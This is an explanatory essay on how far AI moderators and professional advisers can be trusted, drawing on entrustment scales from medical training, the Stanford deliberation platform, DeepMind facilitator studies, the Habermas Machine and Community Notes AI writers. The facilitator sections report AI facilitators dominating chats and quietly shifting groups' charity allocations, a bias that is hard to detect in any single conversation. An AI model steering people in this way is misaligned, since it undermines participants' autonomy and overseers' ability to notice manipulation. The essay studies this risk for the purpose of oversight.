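# AI systems as moderators and professionals, and the trust each role requires

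## What moderators and professionals are trusted to do

A moderator runs or referees a discussion among people who disagree. A professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, gives advice and makes decisions in a field that most clients cannot judge for themselves. Both roles carry considerable power over others, and societies have spent a long time working out who should have that power and how to take it back. AI systems now do parts of each job. Some summarise public debates or rule on online posts, and others renew prescriptions, suggest diagnoses or draft legal papers. As of late 2026 most of them still work under human review, so the question of trust is usually how much of that review could be removed, for which tasks, and on what evidence.

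In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a conversation program whose DOCTOR script simulated a psychotherapist. In *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019), the law professor Claudia Haupt cites that script as a sign that medical advice from machines dates back to the early days of AI, although it seemed new when an advice app arrived on Amazon's Alexa.

### A chair and a family doctor

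Suppose a town holds a meeting on whether to close its main street to cars. The chair decides who speaks and for how long, stops a man who has begun insulting the shopkeepers, and calls the vote when she judges that everyone has heard enough. She needs very little knowledge of traffic to do this, but she does need to be impartial, and both sides need to believe that she is. Even a perfectly fair chair will struggle to run the meeting if half the room thinks she is the mayor's friend. The best test of whether people trust her is whether the losing side accepts her as impartial, since winners rarely complain about the chair.

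A family doctor whose patient has a cough decides what to ask him, whether to listen to his chest, and whether to order an X-ray or send him home. He usually can't tell whether she decided well, even afterwards, because most coughs clear up whatever the doctor does. So he needs her to be competent. He also needs her to be on his side, whereas a moderator who looked after one person's interests that way would be a bad moderator. And if she misses a pneumonia, he needs her to answer for it.

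Some tasks combine the roles of moderator and professional. In *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016), Olle ten Cate gives chairing a family meeting in rehabilitation medicine as an example of a task that a hospital might entrust to a trainee doctor. Whoever chairs that meeting has to give quarrelling relatives a fair hearing but still owes loyalty to the patient.

### Reliance, trust and discretion

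Everyone in the town hall relies on the microphone. To rely on something is to plan as if it will work, which doesn't require being certain that it will or thinking that it owes you anything. People are annoyed if the microphone dies, but the chair wrongs the shopkeepers if she switches it off whenever one of them gets up to speak. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in roughly this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, she held that trust can be betrayed, or at least let down, while mere reliance can only be disappointed.

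Philosophers disagree about what must be added to reliance to make it trust. On a "risk-assessment" view, nothing more is needed, and trusting someone is just judging that the risk of depending on them is low. Russell Hardin thought trustworthy people take your interests into account because it is in their own interest to keep up the relationship. A difficult case for his view is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes having them around to daydream about. They can rely on him, but they would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. For Baier, trust means relying on a person's goodwill towards us, but critics such as Onora O'Neill have replied that we can trust people without presuming they have any.

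For moderators and professionals, the role can carry much of this weight. A traveller who walks into a clinic in a strange town has no idea whether the doctor wishes him well, but he expects her to do what doctors owe their patients. That suggests a workable definition. Trust means giving someone or something discretion over what matters to you, while expecting it to meet the duties of its role. (Philosophers dispute whether a machine can owe anybody anything, and the definition leaves that open.)

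Discretion is the range of decisions a person or system may make without asking first. A chair who reads names off a printed list and stops each speaker at two minutes has almost none, while one who decides when to end the debate has a lot. More supervision leaves less discretion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can monitor and constrain someone to lower their own risk, but past some threshold, the more they do so, the less they trust that person. Trust is also usually limited to particular things, so people at a meeting may trust the chair to run it but not to read their X-rays.

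A person is trustworthy if she has the qualities that would justify trusting her, whether or not anyone does. Patients may trust a charming doctor who is hopeless at medicine, or distrust one who prescribes the right antibiotic, which will still work if they take it. A moderator is in a harder position, because even if she is fair, she has failed at part of her job if half the room rejects her.

In *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education*, Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues (2024) argue that trusting a doctor in training involves more than estimating the odds. A widely cited definition describes trust as willingness to be vulnerable to someone you cannot monitor or control, but they point out that an investor may accept that risk as a bet, putting money into a company he doesn't trust at all. They argue that a bettor can assess ability and even integrity,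 but that trust also requires a belief in the other party's benevolence. In a hospital, this means believing that the trainee is really trying to do right by the patient. This view is closer to Baier's than the role-based definition is, but it sets a demanding standard, and the traveller in the clinic probably doesn't have time to check whether it is met.

### Why people can use a doctor they have never met

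A patient doesn't have to check his doctor's advice himself, because other people have done much of the checking for him. Haupt describes how this works in American law, mostly for medicine. She starts from the gap in knowledge between professional and client, which makes the advice worth having but also leaves the client unable to judge it. Reading a medical website does not close the gap, because the patient still needs someone who can interpret the information and apply it to his case.

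The first protections come before the doctor meets any patients. She has to finish medical school and pass her examinations before a state will license her, so strangers know in advance that her advice is likely to be reliable. Licences also differ in scope of practice, which is the range of tasks, patients or cases the holder may handle. A physician assistant, for example, may do only some of what a physician does. Some reformers now want AI systems to hold licences too.

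Once a doctor takes on a patient, the law treats her as a fiduciary, someone with special obligations to a person who depends on her. Haupt divides these obligations into a duty of care, which is to act competently and diligently, and a duty of loyalty, which is to act in the patient's interest. If the doctor's advice falls outside the range that her profession accepts and the patient comes to harm, he can sue her for malpractice. A man in a bar is free to recommend vinegar for cancer, but a doctor who recommends it to her patient cannot use the First Amendment as a defence. Her profession can also discipline her.

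Courts in malpractice cases judge doctors against customary care. This makes it risky for doctors to innovate, although Haupt notes that courts have sometimes demanded that a trade keep up with progress. The standard also protects a doctor who uses a treatment that nobody can fully explain, if the profession has adopted it. So the law has never required doctors to understand exactly why everything they prescribe works.

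How much of this has to do with trust is debatable. Haupt draws on the health lawyer Mark Hall, who holds that the law takes patients' trust in doctors as a fact and punishes doctors who violate the expectations that come with it. She also cites Robert Gatter, who disagrees and suspects that health care could run on something closer to consumer confidence. The legal framework seems to work on either account, since a patient benefits from fiduciary duty even if he has never heard of it, and he can sue whether he felt betrayed or merely short-changed. Haupt concedes that the framework doesn't always protect the values it exists to protect.

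The chair of a town meeting probably has no licence or formal training, and nobody will sue her for malpractice if she lets one speaker run on. The safeguard is that everyone in the room can see when she skips a raised hand, object on the spot, and choose another chair next time. A patient can't monitor his doctor this way because he wouldn't recognise a mistake, which is a large part of why medicine needs schools, licences and courts.

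Haupt assumed that AI would not entirely replace human doctors for the time being, so the "professional" would still be a person, supervising a machine. She warned that supervision only helps if the supervisor is qualified to do it, and that a medical licence does not show that its holder understands the software.

### The entrustment scale

A licence is close to all-or-nothing, but hospitals hand over work to trainee doctors in steps. In 2005 ten Cate, of University Medical Center Utrecht, introduced a fairly precise way to describe these steps, the "entrustable professional activity". This is a unit of work, such as attending an uncomplicated birth, that a supervisor can hand to a trainee once she is ready for it. Teachers had found it difficult to grade trainees on general qualities such as professionalism and communication. *Entrustment as Assessment* replaces the grade with the question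 of whether teachers can trust a trainee to do a particular task without supervision and, if not, why not.

The answer comes as one of five levels of supervision. For a trainee doctor and a patient with a cough, they look like this:

1. The trainee watches while the supervisor questions and examines the patient.
2. The trainee does it herself, with the supervisor in the room and ready to step in.
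3. The trainee sees the patient alone. The supervisor is close by, comes if she asks, and may check her findings before the patient goes home.
4. The trainee works without supervision, though someone may look over her cases from a distance or the next day.
5. The trainee supervises more junior trainees who are doing the same task.

The most important step is from level 3 to level 4. Level 3 can still include prior review, a human check before the decision takes effect, while level 4 normally allows at most later review, a check afterwards. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* describes level 4 as supervision at a distance or after the fact, so someone may still check the work. But if a patient has taken the wrong drug, a supervisor who checks the next morning is too late to prevent it. The border is a little blurred in practice, since a more detailed version of the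 scale still counts supervision as level 3 when the supervisor is reachable by phone and reviews decisions promptly.

A level of entrustment applies to a particular task, so the same trainee can hold several levels at once. Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues (2017), in *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*, describe a supervisor whose senior student is about to see a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might be able to stay out of the room and judge the student's work from her report. They then change the patient to a 49-year-old man with a cough and chest pain, and ask how the supervisor should adjust. Hospitals can write limits into the definition of a task, for instance by restricting it to patients whose circulation is stable, and can let permission lapse if the trainee goes too long without practice.

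Supervisors make many of these decisions on the spot, several times a day. A lasting decision, which works like a small licence for one task, requires several observers, repeated observation, and conversations about what the trainee would have done if the case had gone differently. Gin and colleagues distinguish trust based on credentials alone, on a first impression, and on accumulated evidence of how the trainee has behaved, and only the last is much use for a lasting decision.

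Ten Cate says a trainee needs ability, integrity, reliability and humility to move up a level. Humility matters more than one might expect, because a supervisor who has left the room knows little beyond what the trainee tells him. He depends on her to notice when she is out of her depth and to come and get him. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437* (2025), a guide for training medical physicists, includes in the same judgement whether a trainee presents results honestly and admits mistakes. A trainee who hides her errors should stay at level 2, however skilled she is.

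*Entrustment Decision Making in Clinical Training* (ten Cate, Hart and colleagues, 2016) observes that entrusting work to trainees carelessly puts patients in danger, while holding back too long can hinder trainees' progress towards working alone. Supervisors also differ in how readily they grant independence, so two trainees given the same amount may not be equally competent.

The numbering of the levels also varies. *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States* uses ratings from 15 training programmes, whose committees placed trainees on a five-level scale twice a year. Level 5 on that scale means working without supervision, which is level 4 on ten Cate's original scale. The five-level scale has no separate level for supervising others.

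The scale works reasonably well for town meetings, though nobody designed it for them. A novice could watch an experienced chair, then run a meeting with the chair beside her, then run one alone with the chair at the back of the hall. The scale fits worst when someone has to decide that she is ready. A senior doctor can make that decision on behalf of patients who will never hear about it, but half the people at a meeting may refuse to accept the novice even if an experienced chair vouches for her.

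## AI moderators in citizens' discussions

Software first took on the tasks a novice chair usually starts with, keeping time and a list of speakers. Since 2018, Stanford University's Online Deliberation Platform has run video discussions without a human moderator, mainly by allocating turns to speak. Researchers have since put language models into group chats to guide what people talk about. Google DeepMind has gone further with the Habermas Machine, a mediator that drafts a statement a divided group might accept. Wording a group's opinion takes far more discretion than allocating turns, which takes hardly any.

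### Queues, clocks and nudges

Stanford's developers designed their platform for Deliberative Polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then poll them again. They don't ask the groups to agree or decide anything. The second poll gives an idea of what the public would think if it had time to study the issue.

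Under Stanford's guidelines, moderators in these groups should not voice opinions or correct false statements, and should step in as little as possible. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Better than Human?* (2025), Alice Siu of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab told a webinar that even after many training sessions, some moderators always added too many of their own views, which could deter citizens from voicing theirs.

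*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the rules that replace this moderator. Eight to fifteen people join a video room with their microphones off. Anyone who wants to talk clicks a button, and either gets the floor at once or joins a queue that the whole room can see. The microphone then opens for 45 seconds while a timer counts down. A speaker who wants to continue has to rejoin the queue at the back. Another button lets people interrupt for 15 seconds and stops the speaker's timer. People mostly use it to report sound problems or to ask what somebody meant.

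In early trials, the developers also considered a weighted queue, which spread speaking time slightly more evenly but was harder to follow. They favored the simple queue, which makes sense if people need to see that a moderator is fair.

The platform also nudges people who stay quiet. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, everyone gets a message on the screen. A participant who has said nothing for about three minutes gets a personal message, which may ask for her view on the argument the group has discussed least. These arguments come from an agenda that people vetted beforehand, not from the software. The platform skips some nudges at random so that the developers can estimate whether they work.

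Participants mostly decide when to change the subject. When one of them clicks "Move On", the others vote in private, and the discussion moves on if at least two people, and more than half of those who reply, are in favour. The software forces the change only when a topic has overrun its time by a fifth, or when the last topic runs out of time.

The platform handles abuse more carefully. It transcribes speech in real time, scores each contribution for toxicity and checks it against a list of words. A high score triggers a poll of the other participants. The result goes to a human supervisor, who decides whether to message, temporarily mute or permanently ban the speaker.

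Equal turns are only one idea of fairness, though. Yen-Ting Hsu, who organises public deliberation in Taiwan, told the same webinar that people with more cultural capital can put together a persuasive case faster than others. A good human chair might give a hesitant speaker longer, or hand out sticky notes to people who prefer writing to talking. Siu accepted the point and said it needed more research.

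### The Finnish citizens' parliament

More than 30,000 people had used the platform by the end of 2025. The best test of whether it can replace a human moderator took place in Finland in November 2023, when researchers from Åbo Akademi and Tampere University invited 30,000 randomly chosen Finns to a "citizens' parliament". Of these, 671 took part, each for one weekend. They discussed four proposals that had each collected 50,000 signatures. Two were about drugs (supervised rooms for drug users, and legal cannabis), and two were about taxes on fuel and diesel cars.

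Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024) report on the event in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*. They drew lots to assign people to three formats. The Stanford software moderated discussions among 237 people, another 234 met online with a human moderator, and 200 met face to face with a human moderator at a Helsinki hotel. The same people moderated online and at the hotel, after four training sessions. They were to step in only if the discussion stalled or if someone dominated, said nothing or was disrespectful. All participants got the same briefing papers and could question experts.

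People learned about the issues in all three formats. Their opinions also moved in the same direction and became less polarised. Herne and Grönlund, in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, conclude that the format made only slight differences to how much people changed. The team had expected this: Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, had predicted equal changes in opinion and knowledge across the formats. (Fishkin and Siu, who both helped to develop the Stanford platform, belonged to the team.)

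The Finnish innovation fund Sitra (2024), which helped to pay for the event, published some averages for each format while the statistical analysis was still under way. On a scale from 0 to 10, support for a trial of supervised drug rooms rose from 5.5 to 6.2 in the automated groups, from 5.4 to 5.9 in the online groups with a human moderator, and from 5.7 to 6.7 face to face. The automated groups moved slightly more than the other online groups, and meeting in person seems to have mattered more than the type of moderator. Fuel prices were an exception, because support for holding them down fell overall but not in the automated groups. This difference, on one topic out of four, could easily be chance, but it is also roughly what one would expect if the moderator were affecting opinions.

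The safest reading of the trial is that software can replace a moderator who does very little, since the human moderators had instructions to do very little. The trial also had no groups without a moderator. Everyone read the same briefing and had the chance to hear the same experts, which may explain most of the results, and the moderator may have hardly mattered. Software that can fill this limited role is still useful, because automated discussions cost considerably less, as Herne points out in Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*. Gelauff and colleagues report that the results of a later randomised trial in Nepal, which used sound without video, mostly agreed with the Finnish ones.

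Opinion change and learning are also poor measures of whether people accepted the moderator as impartial. A moderator can win acceptance more easily in a Deliberative Poll, which makes no decision and so has no losing side, than in the town meeting about the main street, which ends in a vote that the shopkeepers may lose.

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, examines what people do long after a discussion ends. Nearly 1,000 Americans in 104 small groups used the platform to discuss climate change, while nearly 700 others only filled in the questionnaires. The researchers followed up a year later, at the midterm elections. They predicted that supporters of the two parties would move closer together, that people would change their minds for identifiable reasons, and that deliberation would make people more engaged as citizens and so more likely to vote according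 to their policy views. An earlier face-to-face event had affected votes a year later in this indirect way.

This design compares automated deliberation with no deliberation, so any effect on votes could come from the briefing papers or the conversation itself. It wouldn't show whether the software was a better or worse moderator than a person. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people had rated events with human moderators. But they had agreed to come, and surveys suggest that some people would stay away if they heard that AI was running the discussion.

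Fishkin and colleagues call the platform "AI-assisted" and avoid saying that AI facilitates the discussion, because the group itself votes on questions such as whether it has covered a proposal properly. They also hope that whole states, or even the nation, could one day deliberate this way, which would be hard with human moderators.

### Language models that join the conversation

The Stanford platform gives every argument 45 seconds, whether it is brilliant or rambling. A language model can respond to what people have said, so it could help a group more but also do more harm.

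Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tried this at Google DeepMind in two studies with 879 people. Groups of three strangers discussed by text chat how to divide real money among charities. In total, $7,200 went to nine charities, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on how it was split. In each of three rounds, the members divided a budget among three of the charities on their own, talked for five minutes, then each divided it again.

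One study, with 204 people, compared three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini), all given the same short instruction to help the group agree. The other, with 675 people, used only Gemini and had three rounds in random order. In one round, Gemini mainly summarised what people had said. In another, it used a list of common problems in conversations, such as agreeing too early or giving no reasons, and intervened when it detected one. In the remaining round, the group talked without it.

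Parisi and colleagues mainly tested whether a facilitator helped groups of three strangers agree on how to divide a small charity budget. They scored agreement from 0 to 100, where 100 means that all three people chose the same split and 25 means that they agreed no more than chance would predict. Agreement did not rise significantly more with a facilitator than without one. The facilitator may have had little room to help, since the groups were not settling a bitter dispute and the median score after discussion was already 100.

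Participants nonetheless preferred to have a facilitator, and they often said that it made the discussion more inclusive. Ninety comments praised the summarising version for this, and 106 praised the version that looked for problems. The transcripts from the second study give little support to that impression:

| Condition | Turns by the three people | Words by the three people | Words by the facilitator | Inequality of turns |
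|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15.0 | 134 | 0 | 2.22 |
| Summarising | 14.0 | 128 | 186 | 2.39 |
| Looking for problems | 14.0 | 132 | 120 | 2.14 |

These figures are averages per discussion. Inequality is the variance in how many turns each member took, so a lower figure means that people shared the conversation more evenly. The differences in inequality are well within the margin of error. A quiet person spoke about as little as before, but may have felt more included because the facilitator mentioned her point. Feeling heard has some value, but it isn't evidence that the facilitator is good at sharing out the conversation, which is one of a chair's main jobs.

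In the study that compared models, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 500 words in an average five-minute discussion, while the three people in the chat wrote between 100 and 116 words in total. Participants still preferred these two models to Haiku, which wrote less than half as much and left people slightly more room. If developers train AI facilitators on what users say they like, the facilitators could easily end up dominating the discussion.

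The facilitators also changed how groups divided the money. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less when the problem-spotting facilitator was present than when they talked alone, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators anchored the discussion by repeatedly restating splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones. A human chair can have the same effect by reading one proposal back to the group.

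This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If a facilitator chose at random which unusual proposals to repeat, and those proposals were too high as often as too low, the effects should roughly cancel out over 225 groups. A steady drop for one charity suggests that the unusual proposals were mostly off in the same direction, or that the model was more likely to repeat some than others. The researchers designed the studies to measure agreement and did this analysis as an exploration, so it should be repeated before anyone relies on the exact figure.

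A group without a facilitator isn't a perfectly neutral benchmark either, because one confident person can pull the other two towards his favourite charity. But his influence is limited to one group, and a different person may pull the next group the other way. A single model running thousands of discussions could tilt them all in the same direction, so even a small bias is more serious.

Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitator shifted the money. People who cared more about the outcome were also less likely to want no facilitator (a correlation of −0.32). So the people with the most at stake may be the most willing to give up some control, and an organiser couldn't tell from their satisfaction whether the facilitator was steering them. The studies had no human facilitator for comparison, so we can't tell from them whether a person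 would have steered the groups less.

### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

The charity facilitators could influence a decision, but each person still made it in his own words or numbers. A mediator drafts the words. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, which they named after Jürgen Habermas, a German theorist of public debate. The members of a group, up to five in the experiments, don't talk to each other at all. They write to the machine. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the steps:

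1. Each member writes a short paragraph giving an opinion, with reasons, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and writes many candidate statements for the group, perhaps 32 of them.
3. Another model, the "personalised reward model", uses each member's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots and works out which statements win.
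5. The members see the leading statements, rank them for real, and write criticisms of the one that comes top.
6. The machine drafts new statements in the light of the criticisms and holds another simulated election. The members rank the results, and finally say whether they prefer the revised winner or the original.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. The machine predicts most of the ballots in its simulated elections, so its usefulness depends on predicting them accurately. In the 2024 experiments, these predictions contributed more to people's endorsement than any other part of the machine. The developers had trained the predicting model on rankings from real participants, and it outperformed a larger, more modern model without that training.

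To count the ballots, the machine can use the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Suppose it has five residents' opinions on the main street. Two want to ban cars all week and would accept a weekend ban as second best. Two want no ban and would also accept weekends as second best. The last one wants a weekend ban. Only one person's first choice is the weekend ban, but it beats a full ban by three votes to two, and it beats no ban by three votes to two, so it wins. (Sometimes the pairs go round in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then compares the strength of the chains of victories that link the statements.)

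The developers trained the machine on data from 2,110 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through an online research platform. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators and considered them more impartial. The machine took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. Groups were also less divided at the end than at the start. Over-65s were under-represented in the original sample, but a later test on a sample that matched the population gave similar results.

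This shows that the machine was better at one part of a mediator's job, in a setting that suited it. It was compared with people playing the role of mediator. A mediator in a real dispute can also talk to both sides and get them to talk to each other, and the resulting trust may decide whether an agreement lasts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also say that humans are competitive in groups of five, and that the machine is most promising for groups too large for any person to mediate.

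When the machine drafted a statement from people's opinions, it weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the criticisms, it gave the minority more weight than that. Giving extra weight to the people who still object is reasonable if the aim is a text that everyone can accept, but the same text would mislead a council that read it as a summary of local opinion.

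### Can a mediator steer the outcome?

Tessler and colleagues defend the machine partly on the basis of its design. It is unclear how a chatbot that summarises a debate weighs people's opinions, whereas the Habermas Machine uses a defined voting rule that anyone can examine and change. Its statements are also only proposals, which the group can criticise or reject. The 2024 team checked whether bias in the statements had affected how people's beliefs changed, and found no statistical relationship. Participants usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

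The last of these points is the weakest, because people in the charity studies felt more included even though the transcripts showed no increase in inclusion. People who can't tell they are being steered will report no pressure.

The group's power to reject a statement is better protection, but members never see most of the candidate statements that lost the simulated election. They might have accepted several different statements, and the machine chose which ones they saw. A chair who drafts the motions for a town meeting has the same sort of power, even if she counts the votes fairly. The developers made sure that no two candidates were identical, but they did not build in anything to make the candidates represent a range of views.

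An explicit voting rule can also help someone steer the group. An earlier version of the system, from 2022, could treat all preferences equally or consider only those of the most dissatisfied person, and an organiser could pick whichever rule gave the answer he wanted. But if he has to publish the rule, the losing side can see it and object. They can't do this when a facilitator shifts opinion by choosing which remarks to repeat. On this comparison, the Habermas Machine is probably easier to hold to account than the charity facilitators were, even though it has more discretion.

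Tessler and colleagues acknowledge some unsolved problems. The model that predicts members' votes may misread people who don't write in standard English, in which case some votes would be wrong even if they were counted fairly. One remedy would be to show members its predictions and let them correct mistakes. People might also exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement towards their own view, and they could get good at this after using the machine several times.

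The machine's statements are difficult to check when the group is large. With 1,000 opinions, it might produce a bland statement or include views that nobody holds, and no one could easily read all the opinions to find out. The suggested solution is to work in layers, with the machine finding common ground within 100 tables of ten people, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. People could check the statement at each layer. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should run such a system and whether people would still trust it during a real political conflict.

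*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports early results from a public platform where AI agents interview their users and then join discussions while the users are away. The agents write opinions, propose statements and rank them, and users can correct any of this afterwards. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase. Only 33 of the opinions came from interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it looks as if the model's own tendencies were partly replacing the users' views. The Habermas Machine at least starts from paragraphs that people wrote themselves.

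### How much supervision each system needs

The Stanford platform is at about level 4 for timekeeping on the entrustment scale used for trainee doctors. It runs the queue by itself while a few supervisors monitor many rooms. But it has so little discretion in this task that relying on it takes hardly any trust, much like relying on the microphone.

When handling abuse, the platform is closer to level 2, because it raises a flag and a person decides what to do. Gelauff and colleagues are cautious about AI wherever it could irreversibly affect a conversation, so they require a human in the loop for most AI interventions in live discussions. They consider it relatively safe to let AI analyse the results afterwards. Someone can redo a bad analysis, but a citizen whom the software wrongly removes misses the discussion for good. Gelauff and colleagues also want groups to run themselves rather than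 defer to a moderator, so the human in the loop is sometimes the group, which votes on whether to move on.

DeepMind's charity facilitators posted their messages without anyone approving them first, which in practice is level 4. That was acceptable in an experiment with $7,200 at stake. For a real public decision, the evidence would support level 2 at most, with a human moderator present and ready to step in. She would notice a facilitator that insulted someone or wouldn't stop talking, but she might miss the most worrying fault, the shift away from the Global Fund for Women. That shift appeared in averages over many groups, and no single conversation might have looked wrong. Someone would have to compare large numbers of discussions with and without the facilitator to detect it.

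The Habermas Machine fits level 3 best, because it drafts alone and people check the draft before it is used. Unlike a senior doctor, these reviewers are the people the statement is about, so they can judge very well whether it represents them but are poorly placed to judge what else the machine could have proposed. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could edit the drafts before the group sees them, which would add a reviewer with some experience of mediation. They also suggest letting the machine mediate alone where no human is available. That would be close to level 4, and discussions in small groups with no real political stakes can't show whether the machine is ready for it.

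## AI moderators on online platforms

The small groups that used the Habermas Machine could read every statement before accepting it. Nobody can read everything that people post on a large social network, so its owners have to choose which decisions to leave to software. A platform moderator may leave a post up, take it down or attach a note to it. On X, formerly Twitter, AI systems write many of the notes, but human volunteers decide which ones the public sees. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, increasingly lets AI remove posts by itself.

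### How Community Notes chooses a note

X's Community Notes began as a pilot in 2021. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading can propose a note correcting it. According to X's developer documentation, the note can be at most 280 characters and must link to a source. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The software counts these ratings as 1, 0.5 or 0, according to the online explainer *Community Notes by X*. The public sees the note only if volunteers who usually disagree find it helpful.

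To identify such notes, the software tries to predict every rating. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula:

predicted rating = general average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term accounts for volunteers who rate every note generously or harshly. The software infers viewpoint scores from past ratings, without being given anyone's politics, so people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar scores. The note term is the approval that generosity and viewpoint don't explain, and it serves as the note's helpfulness score.

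Suppose someone posts that banning cars has closed half the shops on the main street. One proposed note is a sneer that drivers always exaggerate. Another links to the council's register, which shows that two of forty shops have closed. Supporters of the ban have a viewpoint score of 1 and opponents have −1. The general average is 0.5 and, for simplicity, all the rater terms are zero. Supporters rate both notes helpful, while opponents rate only the second helpful.

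| Note | Rater | Average | Note term | Viewpoints multiplied | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer | Supporter | 0.5 | 0 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Sneer | Opponent | 0.5 | 0 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Register | Supporter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Register | Opponent | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 × 0 = 0 | 1 |

The sneering note gets a note term of zero because viewpoint explains all of its support. It would still get zero if 90 supporters and only ten opponents rated it, and 90% of raters therefore approved, because a high note term would wrongly predict that opponents liked it too. The real calculation is more complicated because the software estimates all the terms together and most people rate very few notes. X's published cut-off for showing a note has generally been a note term of about 0.4, though X revises the algorithm often. In practice, a note also needs at least ten ratings.

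The same arithmetic gives each side something close to a veto. If opponents of the ban agreed to vote down the note about the register, its ratings would match the sneer's, and its note term would fall to zero. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes what looks like such a case. A conspiracy account made a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, and a note refuting it gained helpful status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram, a messaging app, to rate the note unhelpful. About a day later, the note had lost its helpful status. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and one other.

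### How an AI writer gains and loses the right to write

Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed in 2025 that AI systems should write notes alongside people, but that only people should rate them. They argued that trust in a note depends much more on the people who evaluate it than on who drafted it. X accepted the first AI writer that September.

Anyone can build an AI writer for Community Notes, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains how it qualifies. The AI first writes practice notes that no volunteer sees, and software checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have links that work, and at least 98% must be free of harassment and abuse. A model also predicts whether people would find each note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims and avoids opinion.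 The pass mark for this check is low. At least 30% of the practice notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that volunteers have found helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

None of these checks establishes that a note is true. A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the note. The checks also keep out few accounts. Of 65 accounts that started the process, only five failed on the quality of their notes, 13 never finished their 50, and 15 qualified but then published nothing.

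The stricter test begins when volunteers rate the notes. X calculates a "hit rate", the share of a writer's recent notes that volunteers found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may publish the maximum of 500. Volunteers rate 10.4% of human writers' notes helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, not counting notes that few people have rated. An AI writer with the same record would have a hit rate of 1.4%, and X's formula would allow it about five notes a day.

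A writer can lose its daily allowance of notes faster than it gained it. If volunteers reject three of its last five notes that received a verdict, its allowance drops to five notes a day, and if they reject eight of the last ten, it drops to two. A writer with a good record can also choose from more posts. Beginners receive a feed of about 430 posts a day, each with note requests from many users. The largest feed has about 24,000 posts a day and is open only to writers with at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones over the previous 90 days.

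Unlike a trainee doctor, an AI writer never moves beyond level 3 on the entrustment scale. With an excellent record, it can write more notes on a wider range of posts, but volunteers must still approve each note before the public sees it.

### What the AI writers have changed

Miller and colleagues run Community Notes at SpaceXAI and built its most prolific AI writer, the Community Writer. It uses the same public interface as outsiders' systems and has the same limits. Their figures cover four weeks in June 2026.

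Most of the system's work is deciding which posts should not get a note. During those weeks, the largest feed contained about 683,000 posts. A model that predicts which posts will get a helpful note discarded all but 117,000. Versions of Grok, the company's language model, drafted notes for 77,000 of these, and other models rejected most of the drafts. The Community Writer submitted notes on about 9,000 posts, and volunteers found notes on 946 of them helpful. After submitting a note, it checks the ratings every minute and may withdraw the note after as few as three ratings.

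Across all the feeds, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that volunteers found helpful. It used only 22% of volunteers' ratings, partly because it withdraws failing notes early. That matters because volunteers' time is scarce, and Li and colleagues had worried that AI would overwhelm them with notes. On posts where another writer also proposed a note and the Community Writer didn't withdraw its own, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

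An earlier test by outsiders had more mixed results. In Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), volunteers found 13.07% of an AI writer's notes helpful, a better record than 84.7% of individual human writers had. Across all notes, however, they found a larger share of the human ones helpful (18.02%). These results can both be true if a minority of skilled people write a large share of the notes. The AI also submitted its notes later, so they gathered fewer ratings, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. Volunteers actively rejected fewer of the AI's notes, 1.12% compared with 4.13% for people.

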